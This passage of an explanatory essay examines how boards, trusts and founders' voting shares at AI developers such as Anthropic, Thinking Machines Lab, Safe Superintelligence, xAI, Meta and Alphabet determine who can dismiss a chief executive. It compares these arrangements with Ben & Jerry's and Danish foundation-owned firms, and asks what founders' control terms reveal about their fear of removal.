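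There is no public record of the trustees opposing Anthropic's management, but outsiders might not hear about a private objection, and trustees who talk to management early may never need to object in public. The trustees have chosen directors. They also receive advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, and this notice should raise d, the chance that they learn of a breach. Anthropic expects the board, not the Trust, to make the important decisions about its technology. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

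Investors do not seem to expect a confrontation at Anthropic. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader there, took many calls from investment managers before the company's listing, and The Irish Times reported that few of them asked about governance. In November 2023, by contrast, investors asked Anthropic's lawyer about little else. Underwood's calls are weak evidence, since they are one man's experience and by 2026 a prospectus answered many of the questions. Still, an investor who thought a sudden dismissal was likely at a company worth more than $1 trillion would have had good reason to ask.

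### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Some corporate law scholars think the danger is in giving such guardians any power. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors who want profit, then let people those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission. They say this had happened only once before, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where it harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

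When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling there. In 2025 Ben & Jerry's alleged in court that Unilever had removed the brand's chief executive for supporting the social mission, without first consulting the independent board as it had agreed to do.

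The scholars use this history to explain why Anthropic's investors insisted on the power to abolish the Trust. Letting a supermajority of shareholders do so protects investors from obstinate or incompetent trustees. It also means the trustees can act only as long as they do not alienate too many shareholders at once, which limits them most when pursuing the mission is expensive.

But Ben & Jerry's differs from Anthropic in one important way. Its independent board oversaw a subsidiary and could not replace the directors of Unilever, its parent company. Anthropic's trustees elect most of the directors of the whole company, so its executives cannot bypass the trustees by selling a division in quite the same way.

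McDonnell and Rozenshtein point to foundation-owned companies as a more encouraging precedent. In Denmark and some other European countries, nonprofit foundations often control commercial businesses, and the foundations' boards choose their own successors. Most studies find that these companies perform about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. There is less evidence about their effect on society, but it suggests that they do at least as well there too.

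These foundations weaken the claim that Ben & Jerry's is the only precedent, though they too differ from Anthropic's Trust. A foundation usually holds a large financial stake in its company, so it loses money when it misjudges the business. The OpenAI Foundation has such a stake, but Anthropic's trustees deliberately have none. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also warn that the freedom a foundation has to think long-term makes it hard to correct an incompetent or misguided board. Neither precedent involves a company whose staff could leave for a competitor within days.

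### Murati's and Sutskever's companies

Murati and Ilya Sutskever both supplied complaints about Altman before his 2023 dismissal, but they eventually supported his return. Each later left OpenAI to found a company.

Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, which launched publicly in February 2025. Press reports about its first large funding round that year said that her vote on the board would outweigh all the other directors' votes combined. If the terms are as reported, the other directors cannot dismiss her, so a equals zero and the board poses no threat of removal, whatever the values of d, s and L.

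She had an unusually good reason to want this, because OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, named her interim successor, and replaced her two days later. But investors were also competing to fund researchers with her record, so she could have got favourable terms even if she did not fear removal. She has not publicly given the OpenAI crisis as her reason.

The vote does not stop her staff from leaving, and in January 2026 two of her co-founders left for OpenAI. A chief executive whom no director can dismiss may still lose the people she needs, and that prospect may affect her conduct as much as a strong board would.

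Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said their business model would insulate safety work from short-term commercial pressure, and they planned to release no product before a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. Gross, the first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over. Sutskever had voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive and regretted it within three days, so he might want a board that could never dismiss him, or one that could do it properly. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the founders have disclosed very little about who can elect or dismiss the company's directors.

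### Companies with a controlling owner

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. This removed a duty to weigh the public interest but changed little about the power to remove Musk, because he had control before and after. In 2025 xAI combined with his social network X, and in 2026 his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business and then listed its shares. The Straits Times notes that SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk, while Anthropic's listing the same year spread it among seven founders.

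Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder votes at Meta, which protects him from other investors as well as from directors. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings without success, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Investors who cannot threaten a leader's job may have to wait for courts and regulators to impose a cost, after much of the harm has happened.

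Google's parent company, Alphabet, is different because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not control it. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes through shares with extra voting rights that date from before the 2004 listing. No outside body can take control from Page and Brin, but they can have Pichai dismissed, and other investors cannot overrule them. Their threat to dismiss him could deter him more than a threat from a divided board. However, it would deter only conduct that the founders dislike, and they have no obligation to dislike the same things as a safety-minded trustee.

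| Developer | Who could dismiss the chief executive | Main obstacle | When the terms arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four of seven directors | Founders must consent to one of the Trust's four directors | Trust in 2023, founders' vote in 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Reportedly nobody but Murati | Her vote outweighs the rest of the board | 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Not public | 2024 or later |
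| xAI | SpaceX's board | Musk's control of SpaceX | Musk has controlled xAI since 2023 |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg can replace the directors | Before its 2012 listing |
| Alphabet | The board, or Page and Brin through it | None, if the two founders agree | Before the 2004 listing |

### Reading control terms as evidence

A founder who accepts less money or a lower valuation in exchange for protection from removal presumably sees removal as a threat. If founders began asking for more protection after November 2023, that would suggest Altman's dismissal had made them take the threat more seriously, even though he was reinstated. A founder could reasonably want to avoid an attempt to remove him, whether or not it would succeed.

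Founders of technology companies ask for such protection anyway. Lichtenberg reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. So did 41 per cent of all companies that listed that year, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. That may be why investors accept the terms, although the companies with the best prospects are also the ones that can insist on them.

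Given these figures, an outsider can learn only a limited amount from a founder's extra votes. Suppose that every founder who feared removal would obtain extra votes, and that other founders would obtain them at the 2025 rate for technology listings, 48 per cent (15 / 31). The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.48, or about 2.1, which raises an even chance that the founder feared removal to about 67 per cent. Some of the founders in Ritter's figures probably feared removal, so the true ratio could be somewhat higher. But not every founder who fears removal gets the votes he wants, which would lower it.

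Anthropic's Class F share protects the founders against public shareholders, who had no votes until the company listed. UA.News reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the structure could also make an unwanted merger or takeover harder. The founders took this protection in the autumn of 2026, as the listing approached, rather than in 2024, when the Trust was due to gain a board majority and OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive was still recent. That timing fits the ordinary explanation, protection against public shareholders, better than fear of a similar dismissal.

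The founders' say over one of the Trust's four directors is harder to explain as a defence against the stock market, because public shareholders don't help choose that director. It limits the Trust, the only independent body that could assemble a majority against Amodei. The founders may have wanted it because they remembered what four directors did at OpenAI, where they had all once worked. They may also have wanted to reassure investors, or to stop trustees with little business experience from choosing an unsuitable director. None of them has publicly given the OpenAI case as the reason.

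Musk has come closest to saying that he fears being removed. On a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, he asked whether investors could oust him after he had built an army of robots, and he argued for more voting power at the company. He blamed the firms that advise shareholders how to vote and did not mention OpenAI's board.

Murati may also have thought in 2025 that a board could easily remove her, as OpenAI's board had removed Altman. If her vote does outweigh those of all her directors combined, she no longer has reason to think so.
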